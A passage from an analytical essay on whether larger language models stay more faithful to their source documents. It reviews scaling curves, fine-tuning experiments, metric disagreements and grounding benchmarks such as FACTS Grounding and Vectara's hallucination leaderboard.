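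Research on learning curves gives one theoretical reason to expect an exponential. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains that progress over repeated trials is exponential when each trial removes a fixed share of the uncertainty, and follows a power law when the learner is working through a long tail of rare situations. The argument is about trials, and the paper also stresses that "exponential" means nothing until the horizontal axis is specified. If something similar held for model size, the exponential should fit best on E2E and ViGGO, which each cover one narrow domain. Pythia's results don't show this pattern, since the exponential was also the best-fitting curve on the three broader datasets.

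### Levelling off at 3 to 4 billion parameters

Mahapatra and colleagues conclude that inconsistency falls rapidly up to about 3–4B parameters and then stabilises. In the exponential fits without a large margin of error, $\beta$ was between −1.8 and −0.6. They don't state the unit of $x$, but it must be billions of parameters. If it were millions, the removable error would already have vanished in the smallest model, at 70M, and the curves would be flat throughout.

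The removable error halves each time model size increases by $\ln 2 / |\beta|$, which is 0.39B at the fast end of the range and 1.16B at the slow end. The table shows the share of removable error left at various sizes, relative to a hypothetical model of size zero.

| Size | Left if β = −0.6 | Left if β = −1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 74% | 41% |
| 1B | 55% | 17% |
| 2B | 30% | 2.7% |
| 3.5B | 12% | 0.2% |
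| 7B | 1.5% | under 0.001% |
| 12B | 0.07% | effectively none |

If a model family had a removable error of 0.30, a floor of 0.20 and $\beta = -0.6$, its inconsistency would be about 0.36 at 1B, 0.24 at 3.5B and 0.20 at 7B. Doubling the parameters from 3.5B to 7B would reduce inconsistency by about 0.03. With $\beta = -1.8$, the reduction would be less than 0.001.

These returns diminish in the stronger sense, with each doubling of model size as well as with each added billion parameters. On an exponential curve, the largest gain comes from a doubling that starts at the halving size, which is between 0.39B and 1.16B here, and each later doubling brings a smaller gain. The invented family in the first section gains the same amount with each doubling, so it would not follow this law.

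However, the position of the bend is much less certain than "3–4B" suggests. None of the 19 models is between 3B and 6.7B. Pythia jumps from 2.8B to 6.9B, OPT from 2.7B to 6.7B and BLOOM from 3B to 7B, so the bend is at the edge of a gap and its location depends on the fitted curve. If errors kept falling until 5B, the study could not detect it. Each curve's floor depends on the one or two models above the gap, and the study includes no model larger than 13B.

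### Do newer families follow the same curve?

OPT and BLOOM date from 2022 and Pythia from 2023, and the early levelling may be partly specific to models of that generation. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested OPT and Pythia models up to 30B on knowledge-intensive tasks and found minimal gains in accuracy beyond 1–2B, though prediction error kept falling. Some of this flatness reflects tasks the models could not do at any size. On mathematics questions, they scored 19–20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing.

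The results in the previous section allow a rough check on newer models. An exponential has three adjustable numbers, so it can exactly fit the errors at three sizes of any model family, as long as each added billion parameters reduces errors by less than the one before. The fit therefore can't test whether the exponential law holds, but it gives the rate and floor that each family would need if it did.

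| Family | Measure of error | β | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | Share of responses with an error, from Yang and colleagues | −0.98 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 3B, 7B) | 1 minus the *RSAT* faithfulness score | −0.94 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | 1 minus the *RSAT* faithfulness score | −0.31 | −0.04 |

Errors in both Qwen families fall at rates within the range that Mahapatra and colleagues reported, which is striking given how different the tasks and measures are. Llama 3's errors fall at about half the slowest rate in that range, leaving a third of the removable error at 3.5B parameters. Its fitted error floor is also negative, which is impossible.

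The three Qwen3 points are also too few to single out one curve, since a power law with $\alpha$ of about −2.5 and a floor of 0.135 passes through them just as exactly.

Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025) extended their February study to six model families in *Exponential Scaling of Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation with Fine-Tuned LLMs*, a journal version published that October, and again found that factual inconsistency decays exponentially with model size. The journal version adds human evaluation, where the original had only automatic metrics. It also compares QLoRA with full fine-tuning and with prefix-tuning, which trains a short set of vectors to steer the model without changing its weights. It reports exponential decay with computing power and with the amount of fine-tuning data as well, and offers a mathematical argument for why inconsistency should decay this way.

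This makes it less likely that the exponential is a quirk of one fine-tuning method or of the automatic metrics. But the evidence still comes from one research group and from fine-tuned models writing short texts, and the group's earlier *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) pointed the other way. The February study also left prompting without fine-tuning to future work, a significant gap because people usually give a model a document and an instruction, not thousands of worked examples. After fine-tuning on 37,000 restaurant descriptions, a 3B model may well score close to the best possible on that task but still be much less reliable than a 12B model on an unfamiliar contract.

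### Scaling curves for related abilities

Other recent scaling studies, which measure abilities close to faithfulness, found different curves. Segun, Olatunji, Bissyandé and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references without being shown any documents. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of model size combined with how well the training data covered the topic. The two variables explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within single families. On such a curve, the odds of success rise as a power of model size, so errors near the top shrink as a power law rather than exponentially. If both results hold, parametric knowledge keeps growing with model size well after faithfulness to short tables has flattened.

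*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) fitted a law with three inputs: model size, the amount of pre-training text, and the amount of text available for retrieval. The paper measures task performance, which only partly reflects faithfulness. The law predicted held-out retrieval curves with an average error of 6.3%. The error rose to 11.0% when the law was extrapolated to a new model size, mainly because its predictions for the 30M model were poor. Nearly all the benefit of retrieval came early in the range tested.

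The models that benefited most from retrieval differed by metric. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for smaller models with less pre-training. But larger models with more pre-training gained more on metrics that compared that answer with competing ones or counted correct choices. The same models and documents can thus support opposite conclusions about size, which is a good reason to distrust any scaling law for faithfulness checked with only one kind of score. For comparison, *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025) found that models of different sizes used retrieved context at roughly the same rate.

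Neither of the laws that Mahapatra and colleagues tested can describe faithfulness that improves and then gets worse as models grow, because each can only rise, fall or stay flat. *When Less is More* (2026) reports that kind of reversal in context compression, where one model condenses a text into a short series of vectors and a second model works from those instead of the text. The researchers trained compressors from 0.6B to 90B parameters and asked questions about passages with altered facts, such as Einstein being born in France.

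With 16-fold compression, the share of answers that matched the passage was 0.82, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.81 for Qwen3 compressors of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B. A curve fitted to those four sizes would be flat and predict about 0.82 at 32B, but the 32B compressor scored 0.67. Llama 3.2 compressors peaked at 0.82 at 3B and fell to 0.65 at 90B. The overlap between the reconstructed and original wording hardly changed in either family. These figures show that it is risky to extend a plateau to untested sizes, and the curves for Pythia, OPT and BLOOM stop at 13B. They don't show that a 32B model is less faithful to a document in its prompt, because compression discards information that an ordinary model reading the passage would still have.

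## Fine-tuning experiments in which larger models were less faithful

In some fine-tuning experiments, larger models kept less closely to the text in their prompt. The clearest case is *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Learning for Generation* (Xu, Patwary and colleagues, October 2022), which trained GPT-style models of 357M, 1.3B and 8.3B parameters to hold conversations and summarise news. The main aim was to compare full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with parameter-efficient methods that freeze the original model, including prefix-tuning and adapters (small trainable layers added to the frozen network).

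### Conversations about Wikipedia passages

The conversations came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia passages when replying. Each model received the passage that the human speaker had used. The faithfulness score is the share of replies that an entailment scorer classified as following from the passage and the conversation so far.

| Training examples | Size | Prefix-tuning | Adapters | Full fine-tuning |
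|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 357M | 0.815 | 0.800 | 0.751 |
| 5,000 | 1.3B | 0.768 | 0.749 | 0.713 |
| 5,000 | 8.3B | 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.700 |
| 74,000 | 357M | 0.788 | 0.767 | 0.762 |
| 74,000 | 1.3B | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.750 |
| 74,000 | 8.3B | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.720 |

The score fell with both increases in model size, for every training method and both amounts of data. For prefix-tuning, the total drop was 0.063 with 5,000 examples and 0.067 with 74,000, or roughly 0.014 per doubling of model size. A drop in all twelve comparisons is hard to attribute to noise, though they all depend on the same three base models.

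The evidence from news summaries is weaker. Xu and colleagues used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and scored the outputs with another classifier, FactCC. From the smallest model to the largest, the score fell from 0.252 to 0.231 with prefix-tuning and from 0.232 to 0.227 with full fine-tuning. With adapters, it rose slightly at 1.3B before falling. All the scores are so low that small differences may mean little.

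The larger models got better at predicting what people had written, even as their faithfulness scores fell. In a cross-domain test on Wizard of Wikipedia with prefix-tuning, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the human replies, fell from 8.35 at 357M parameters to 6.06 at 8.3B. The larger models were apparently better at imitating people who did not keep to the evidence themselves.

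### References that go beyond the evidence

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. Many of the human-written replies and summaries contain information from outside the evidence, so a model learns to add such information. Larger models also memorise more about the world, which gives them more to add.

There is good evidence that the references are at fault. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022) examined Wizard of Wikipedia and two similar datasets, and found that more than 60% of the human replies were unsupported by the passages. Many of these replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences, while others stated facts that the passage did not contain. The usual training objective does not correct this because, as Maynez and colleagues point out, it maximises the probability of the reference, word by word, whether or not the source supports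 it.

Suppose a training example pairs the Matterhorn's row from the earlier table (4,478 m, first climbed in 1865) with this reference summary: "The Matterhorn, on the border of Switzerland and Italy, was first climbed in 1865." The row doesn't mention any countries, but fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the reference, including "Switzerland" and "Italy". The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A small model that gives "Switzerland" a probability of 0.02 has a penalty of 3.9, while a larger model that has already learned where the Matterhorn is might give it 0.5, for a penalty of 0.7. Using memorized facts reduces the larger model's penalty, so training makes it more likely to use them.

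The small model can still learn that descriptions of mountains usually include a location. Given the Grossglockner's row, it might write "in Switzerland", while the larger model correctly writes "in Austria". Both additions are unfaithful because the row doesn't list a country. More accurate additions don't lower faithfulness, so for it to fall with size, larger models must add things more often. Xu and colleagues did not separate true additions from false ones, so we can't tell from their results whether memory was responsible. The entailment scorer may also reject remarks like "I love that film", so larger models could have scored lower just because they imitated human small talk more closely.

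Their results also support the first reason less well than they suggest. They write that faithfulness fell as the number of training examples grew from 5,000 to 74,000, which would make sense if the models learned to be unfaithful from the examples. Faithfulness did fall with prefix-tuning and adapters, but with full fine-tuning the score rose at all three sizes, by 0.011, 0.037 and 0.020. Full fine-tuning overfits easily on small datasets, which may have hidden the effect of the noisy references.

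*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) changed the references directly. It divided the XSum training set into about 50,000 clean examples and 150,000 noisy ones, whose summaries named people, places or other entities missing from the article. Models trained on noisier mixtures produced more non-factual entities. They also scored higher on word overlap with the references, so a developer tracking only that measure would have preferred the noisier data.

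*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) describes a method for rewriting unsupported sentences in reference summaries of hospital stays. Models trained on the revised summaries were much more faithful than models trained on the originals, in both automatic and human evaluations. They also beat models trained on a filtered set that left out poor examples.

These two experiments show that noisy references make models less faithful, but they were not designed to test whether the effect is greater in larger models. Testing that would require training several sizes on both clean and noisy versions of the same references. Roit and colleagues came closest to such a test when they rewarded entailment while training models on BBC summaries. Human raters found no visible difference in faithfulness between the resulting 220M and 11B models. Since the reward also changed the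 training method, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the references, but it suggests that the decline with size is avoidable.

### Two conclusions from the same twelve models

Data-to-text research also produced a reversal, and then reversed it again. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, from July 2024, covers twelve models from the BART, T5, OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 families, ranging from 139M to 13B parameters. It uses the same five datasets as the scaling study in the previous section and concludes that larger models tend to be less faithful. The faithfulness score was BARTScore:

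$$\text{BARTScore}(s,g)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(g_i\mid s,g_1,\dots,g_{i-1})\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $s$ is the data written out as text, $g$ is the output, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the output. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a separate BART model assigns to each token of $g$, given $s$.

For OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the largest model in the family had a lower BARTScore than the smallest in 13 of 15 comparisons, one for each family on each dataset. Most of these falls were tiny, with 11 of the 13 at 0.003 or less. The largest was for OPT on the restaurant dataset E2E, from 0.057 to 0.050. For BART and T5, the score fell in three comparisons, rose in five and tied in two.

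BARTScore is based on how predictable a text's wording is, not on whether its claims match the source. "The Eiger is 3,967 m high" and "Climbers on the Eiger top out at 3,967 m" are equally faithful to the table, but the second will probably score lower because its wording is less predictable. If larger models vary their wording more, their scores can fall even if they make no more errors.

One of the study's examples shows that its notion of faithfulness is unclear. The data for a restaurant called The Waterman include "familyFriendly=yes", while the reference calls it "child-friendly". Three of the four models shown wrote "child friendly", and Llama 2 13B wrote "family friendly". The study counts this against the larger model for missing the difference between the data and the reference, although the model's wording is the closest to the data.

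Four months later, *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) reported on the same twelve models and five datasets and concluded that size generally improves consistency. On WebNLG, AlignScore, one of the four metrics, rose from 0.610 for the smallest BLOOM model to 0.780 for the largest. For OPT on ViGGO, it rose from 0.544 to 0.636. There were exceptions, such as a slight fall for OPT on WikiTableText. The table shows what changed across these two studies and the February 2025 study that fitted the exponential curves.

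| | July 2024 | November 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | BART, T5, OPT, BLOOM, Llama 2 | The same | Pythia, OPT, BLOOM |
| Fine-tuning | Full for BART and T5, QLoRA for the rest | QLoRA | QLoRA |
| Main decoding method | Beam search | Nucleus sampling | Nucleus sampling |
| Metrics | BARTScore | SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, QAFactEval, NEOverlap | SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, QAFactEval, UniEval-Fact |
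| Effect of size on faithfulness | Mostly negative | Mostly positive | Positive, then flat |

The choice of models can't explain the first reversal, because the models were the same. For OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the fine-tuning method was also the same, so the remaining possible explanations are the metric and the decoding method.

The metrics differ in what they treat as evidence, as well as in their formulas. BARTScore compared each output with the data, whereas Mahapatra and Garain describe using the reference text as the evidence. In one of their examples from E2E, the reference calls a restaurant "reasonably priced" although the data give no price. A model that adds the same phrase is unfaithful to the data but consistent with the reference. If larger models imitate references more closely, they could score worse against the data and better against the references, so both studies' measurements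 could be correct.

The human ratings in the November study are evidence against that explanation, because the three raters compared the outputs with the source data. The larger model had a lower share of outputs with incorrect or irrelevant facts in seven of nine comparisons. On E2E, for example, the share was 23% for T5-base and 15% for T5-large. Llama 2 showed no clear trend, with one tie, one rise and one fall.

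These ratings are weak evidence, however. The study describes majority votes on 20 texts for each model and dataset, so every figure should be a multiple of 5%, but most of the published ones are not. If the samples were that small, a difference of a few percentage points in any one comparison means very little. Larger models still have better ratings overall, and the ratings are more direct evidence about errors than BARTScore.

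### The most likely text and sampled text

Mahapatra and colleagues repeated their February 2025 analysis with other decoding methods, including greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. With these two methods, inconsistency sometimes rose with model size on E2E and ViGGO, although it fell with size under sampling.

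The rise was limited to a few models and datasets. The study's graph captions mention it for OPT on E2E with all four metrics and both decoding methods, and for BLOOM on E2E in half of those cases. They mention it only once for ViGGO and never for Pythia.

This explains part of the July 2024 result, since that study used beam search and its largest fall in BARTScore was also for OPT on E2E. But it found smaller falls for OPT and BLOOM on WikiTableText and WebNLG too, where the later study reports no such anomaly with beam search. BARTScore is the more likely cause of those falls.

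Mahapatra and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why larger models were less faithful. Decoding methods that choose high-probability tokens may reinforce factual errors in the training data. Alternatively, larger models may overfit to E2E and ViGGO because each covers one narrow domain. Neither hypothesis explains why faithfulness fell with size in OPT but not in Pythia, since both families were fine-tuned on the same examples.

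Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the errors and the domain independently. They could remove the unsupported facts from E2E's references and retrain models of every size. If unfaithfulness no longer rose with model size, errors in the references would be the likely cause. If it still rose, overfitting would be more plausible, and adding similar errors to a broad dataset such as DART should then have little effect. An easier first check would be whether the facts that larger models add under greedy decoding are the ones that training references add most often.

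Sampling may also exaggerate how much faithfulness improves with size. Suppose a small model gives the correct word a probability of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.15, while a larger model gives them 0.93 and 0.04. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, the setting in the November 2024 study, would choose between these two words in both cases. The small model would write the wrong one about 16% of the time and the larger model about 4%. With greedy decoding, both would always write the correct one. Some of the improvement with size under sampling could therefore come from larger models being more confident, even if their first choices are no more faithful. Comparing greedy and sampled outputs from each model would show how large this effect is.

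### Prompting with retrieved evidence

In *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Google researchers Aksitov, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied whether scale helps when a model answers from retrieved evidence. They gave PaLM models of 8B, 62B and 540B parameters the same 100 conversations, with and without the passage that supported the correct answer. They prompted the models without fine-tuning them on the dataset.

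An entailment classifier scored attribution, which is faithfulness to the passage. It agreed with human raters 75% of the time at first, and 87% of the time when it compared each answer with two sentences of the passage at a time. PaLM itself scored fluency, meaning whether a reply made sense in the conversation. The combined score, an F1, is low if either attribution or fluency is low.

With the supporting passage and the full conversation in the prompt, the combined score rose with each step in model size. It also rose when Aksitov and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 0.7 to 0. The two changes helped about as much as each other, so an 8B model at temperature 0 did about as well as a 62B model at 0.7. In this test, larger models still scored higher at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token.

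An 8B model could match the ordinary results of the 540B model when Aksitov and colleagues generated seven answers to each question with different prompts and chose the one with the best automatic scores. They then evaluated the chosen answers with the same scores, which probably overstates the gain, much as reusing the DeBERTa scorer could have in *RSAT*.

The contrast with Wizard of Wikipedia may be partly due to fine-tuning. Both tests involve conversations based on a passage, but the PaLM models were not fine-tuned on replies that mostly went beyond their passages. The tasks also differed. Aksitov and colleagues note that a sensible answer in their dataset is usually one that the evidence supports. They expect different results on chattier datasets, where an engaging reply may have little to do with the evidence.

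### What later training teaches

More recent fine-tuning experiments support the idea that training data determine how much a model relies on its evidence. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B on exam questions in subjects such as law and health. Each training question came with eight documents, and the researchers varied how many were from the question's own subject. Across the range of sizes, models trained with more relevant documents used helpful documents better but also followed misleading ones more often. A model that repeats a misleading document is wrong but faithful, so the training made the models more reliant on their evidence.

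The balance of training examples also affects faithfulness. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on more questions with answers made models more likely to invent an answer when the context was insufficient. Training on more examples of declining to answer reduced invented answers but made models decline too often.

The strongest recent evidence that larger models can be less faithful comes from a later stage of training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. The gap between the shares of faithful summaries in the two conditions measures how much contradicting the model's beliefs reduces faithfulness. The Tulu 3 model family has public checkpoints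 from each stage of training, which show when the effect of size appears.

| Stage of training | Gap at 8B | Gap at 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Preference training | 26.1 points | 31.2 points |
| Final model | 23.2 points | 31.4 points |

After supervised fine-tuning, the 70B model was no worse than the 8B model. It fell behind during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. On documents about safety or social bias, the share of its summaries that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that faithful summaries of unsafe or false claims appeared as rejected answers in the preference data, and that models then also became less faithful to claims that had nothing to do with safety but contradicted what they had learned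 earlier.

The problem arises only when the model disagrees with the source. Faithfulness stayed near its maximum on documents that agreed with the models' beliefs, and the gap was close to zero on subjective questions, where the models had no firm belief. These results don't suggest that a larger model is worse at summarising an ordinary report that doesn't contradict its beliefs.

In these experiments, larger models were less faithful mainly where training rewarded departures from the evidence. Some models were trained to imitate human replies that went beyond the evidence, and others were probably trained to treat faithful summaries of disputed claims as the worse answers. The data-to-text decline is less certain, because it depended on the BARTScore metric or, for OPT and BLOOM on narrow datasets, on decoding that favours the most likely text. None of the experiments compared model sizes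 using training references that stayed within the evidence, so they don't show whether larger models would also be less faithful under that condition.

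## Benchmark scores of released models at different sizes

Benchmarks of released models resemble ordinary use more closely than the fine-tuning experiments do, because the models get a document and an instruction but no further training. These benchmarks also cover newer and larger models, though differences in how developers trained the models can be mistaken for effects of size.

### Gemma models on FACTS Grounding

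The FACTS Grounding test, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched in December 2024, contains 1,719 examples. Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a call for a summary, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. A response fails if it contains an unsupported claim or doesn't properly address the request. The score is the percentage of responses that pass, averaged over three judge models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

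The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives scores for two generations of Google's open Gemma models, including scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answer from memory. The gains per doubling below use the sizes in the models' names.

| Model | FACTS Grounding | Gain per doubling | SimpleQA | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 43.8 | – | 2.8 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.0 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
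| Gemma 2 27B | 62.4 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 36.4 | – | 2.2 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 16.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9 | −0.8 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

In Gemma 3, the grounding score rose by 33.7 points from 1B to 4B and by 5.7 from 4B to 12B, then fell by 0.9 from 12B to 27B. Gemma 2's score had already leveled off by 9B. The gains shrink per doubling of model size as well as per added billion parameters, and in both generations most of the improvement comes before 12B.

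This all-or-nothing scoring makes the small models look further behind than a count of individual claims would. If every response made ten independent claims and failed only when at least one was unsupported, scores of 36.4, 70.1 and 75.8 would mean that 90.4%, 96.5% and 97.3% of claims were supported, which is still a large improvement followed by a small one.

With 1,719 examples, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the drop from 12B to 27B could be chance. The lack of improvement is harder to attribute to chance. If Gemma 3 had kept improving by 3.6 points per doubling after 12B, the 27B model would have scored about 80. It scored 5 points lower, a gap of a little over two standard errors when the uncertainty in the earlier gain is included.

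On SimpleQA, by contrast, the gain per doubling grew at every step, and the 27B model answered more than one and a half times as many questions correctly as the 12B. SimpleQA scores are low and have more room to rise than a grounding score of 75, but scores also rose on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 83.8 for the 12B model to 89.0 for the 27B. Google compared the models on ten benchmarks, and FACTS Grounding was the only one on which the 27B model did worse than the 12B.

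The 27B model was trained on little more text than the 12B, but it still did better on the other nine tests. If a shortage of text held it back, the shortage would have to affect the use of documents in particular, which also makes this explanation less likely.

### How much the plateau can move

Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's commercial models, scored 84.6 in the same comparison, so the test allows scores higher than about 75. Gemma 2 levelled off near 62 and Gemma 3 near 75, so 75 is not a fixed limit for models with 27 billion parameters either. At that size, the score rose by 12.5 points from one generation to the next.

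Gemma 3 4B scored 70.1 and Gemma 2 27B scored 62.4, even though the older model had nearly seven times as many parameters and was trained on far more text. Google had changed several things between the two generations, including the later stages of training, where it added examples that encourage models to base answers on the supplied text. The comparison can't show which change mattered, but together they outweighed a large difference in size. They did not always make up for smaller size, since Gemma 3 1B scored 7.4 points below Gemma 2 2B.

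For the Gemini models, as for the two largest Gemma 3 models, grounding was the only one of the ten tests on which the more capable model scored lower. Google sells a cheaper Flash version and a more capable Pro version of Gemini. It doesn't publish the size of either, though Pro is presumably larger. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 82.9 and 1.5 Pro scored 80.0, while 2.0 Flash scored 84.6 and 2.0 Pro scored 82.8. On SimpleQA, Pro scored much higher than Flash in both generations, by 24.9 to 8.6 for Gemini 1.5 and 44.3 to 29.9 for Gemini 2.0.

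Scores in the next generation followed the expected order again. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published scores, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8, Flash at 85.3 and the still cheaper Flash-Lite at 84.1. Pro's 3.7-point lead over Flash-Lite is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is small compared with the 33.7-point gap between Gemma 3 1B and 4B. Flash-Lite roughly matched the best Gemini 2.0 model, which is another sign that newer training can substitute for size.

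Some of the steepness at the bottom of the Gemma 3 curve may come from differences other than parameter count. The 1B model had less training text and can read only 32,000 tokens at a time, against 128,000 for the others. The longest documents in the test are about 32,000 tokens, so some may not have fit in the 1B model's context along with the request. All four sizes also learned to imitate the word probabilities of a larger "teacher" model, so their scores partly reflect how well each size can imitate it.

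### Summaries of short news articles

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has run a public leaderboard since 2023 that covers many more model families. Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a concise summary that uses only information from the article. A classifier called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

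The first version of the leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Some models refused to summarise certain documents, so the published rates cover the 831 that every model summarised. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which describes the test, gives a median length of about 217 words. The rates below are percentages from Vectara's table of 12 August 2025, as preserved in the *hallucination-leaderboard* entry on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. The Llama column again mixes releases 3.2 (1B and 3B) and 3.1 (the rest).

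| Size | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6B | 25.2 | 3.7 | – | – |
| 1–1.7B | 15.8 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 20.7 |
| 3–4B | 7.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| 7–12B | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 14B | 4.2 | 2.2 | – | – |
| 27–32B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – |
| 70–72B | 4.3 | – | – | 5.0 |
| 405B | – | – | – | 3.9 |

Qwen 2.5's hallucination rate fell steeply up to 7B, where it was a ninth of the rate at 0.5B. It stopped improving after that, and the 72B model did slightly worse than the 7B. Llama 3 also made most of its progress by 8B. The standard error of a 3% rate on 831 documents is about 0.6 points, so the small differences among the larger models may be noise. Even Llama 405B, with fifty times as many parameters as Llama 8B, differs from it by only 1.5 points, or about one and a half standard errors of the difference.

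Qwen3's scores hardly changed with size. Across models from 0.6B to 32B parameters, the best and worst scores differ by 2.2 points, or about 18 of 831 summaries. On the table questions that Yang and colleagues used, by contrast, the error rate more than halved between Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. A 0.6B model may be large enough to restate a short news story but too small to find and combine the right cells of a table.

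The two smallest Qwen3 models wrote summaries averaging 65 to 69 words, and the four larger ones averaged 78 to 88. A longer summary contains more claims, any of which can make it fail, so the raw hallucination rates understate the difference between sizes. Dividing each rate by the average summary length roughly corrects for this.

| Qwen3 size | Hallucination rate | Average length in words | Failed summaries per 1,000 words written |
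|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 3.7% | 65.3 | 0.57 |
| 1.7B | 4.4% | 69.0 | 0.64 |
| 4B | 2.7% | 87.7 | 0.31 |
| 8B | 3.0% | 78.2 | 0.38 |
| 14B | 2.2% | 82.4 | 0.27 |
| 32B | 2.8% | 82.4 | 0.34 |

By this measure the rate halves between 1.7B and 4B and then stays about the same, much like the curves in other studies. The correction is crude because it assumes errors are equally likely throughout a summary. Still, it shows that larger models can be improving even when their hallucination rate is flat, if they also write longer summaries.

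On both Vectara's benchmark and FACTS Grounding, Gemma 3 improved up to 12B, and the 27B was no better. The benchmarks disagree on Gemma 2. The 9B model scored 18.2 points higher than the 2B on FACTS Grounding, but it hallucinated more often on Vectara's articles, in 10.1% of summaries against 7.0%. The Vectara difference is a little over two standard errors, and longer summaries account for only part of it. FACTS Grounding uses much longer documents and also fails responses that don't address the request, so a weak model has more ways to lose points there.

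The ranking of families also depends on the test. In *RSAT*, which tested models on tables, Qwen 2.5 had a wide lead over Llama 3 at smaller sizes, but the lead vanished at the largest sizes. On the news articles, the two families are about level at 3B, with rates of 7.0% and 7.9%, and Qwen leads at the larger size, with 2.8% against 5.4%. The two results need not conflict, because *RSAT* trained its models before testing them, but anyone claiming that Qwen generally needs fewer parameters to be faithful would have to explain both.

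### The same two sizes on different tasks

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents a second test that covers several kinds of evidence. Its judge, FaithJudge, is a language model that is shown other responses to the same source, with their errors marked by human annotators. The paper reports results for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on four sets of material. The figures below are the shares of responses that contained a hallucination or, in a few cases, that the judge found invalid.

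| Task | Responses per model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of articles chosen for difficulty | 72 | 44% | 44% |
| Summaries of other articles | 150 | 13% | 9% |
| Answers to questions from passages | 139 | 12% | 4% |
| Descriptions of businesses from structured data | 150 | 51% | 22% |
| All four together | 511 | 28.4% | 16.4% |

The 70B model had 61 fewer bad responses in total, including 44 fewer on the last task, writing an overview of a business from a structured record of its details. On the articles chosen for difficulty, each model failed 32 times out of 72. The gap on the other summaries is small enough to be chance, but the gap on passage questions is probably real.

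The plateau that Mahapatra and colleagues found at 3–4B came from fine-tuned models only. For the business descriptions, the models were given only a prompt, and the 70B model made less than half as many faulty descriptions as the 8B. This suggests that fine-tuning can hide part of the benefit of size.

However, the whole gap cannot be attributed to size. The 70B model is from a later release, and on Vectara's news articles, the rate at 70B fell from 5.0% in release 3.1 to 4.0% in release 3.3. Phi-4, a 14B Microsoft model, failed on 25% of the business descriptions, close to the 70B Llama model's 22%, and its overall rate of 17.0% was also close to that model's. Llama 4 Maverick, a newer and much larger model that uses only part of its network for each token, had an overall rate of 20.6%.

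### Longer and harder articles

By August 2025, Vectara's first set of articles could no longer distinguish the better models from one another. In the table that Ecosyste.ms preserves, 47 models have a hallucination rate below 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a rate of 1.9% and the newer, more capable GPT-4 has a rate of 1.8%, a difference of about one summary. A study of model size that relied on this set would find a plateau among strong models even if some of them were much better at harder tasks.

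Vectara replaced the set around the time of Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025. The new one has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. The company considers about half of them highly complex, like a page from a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. Having more articles cuts the standard error of a 3% rate to about 0.2 points, which makes much smaller differences detectable.

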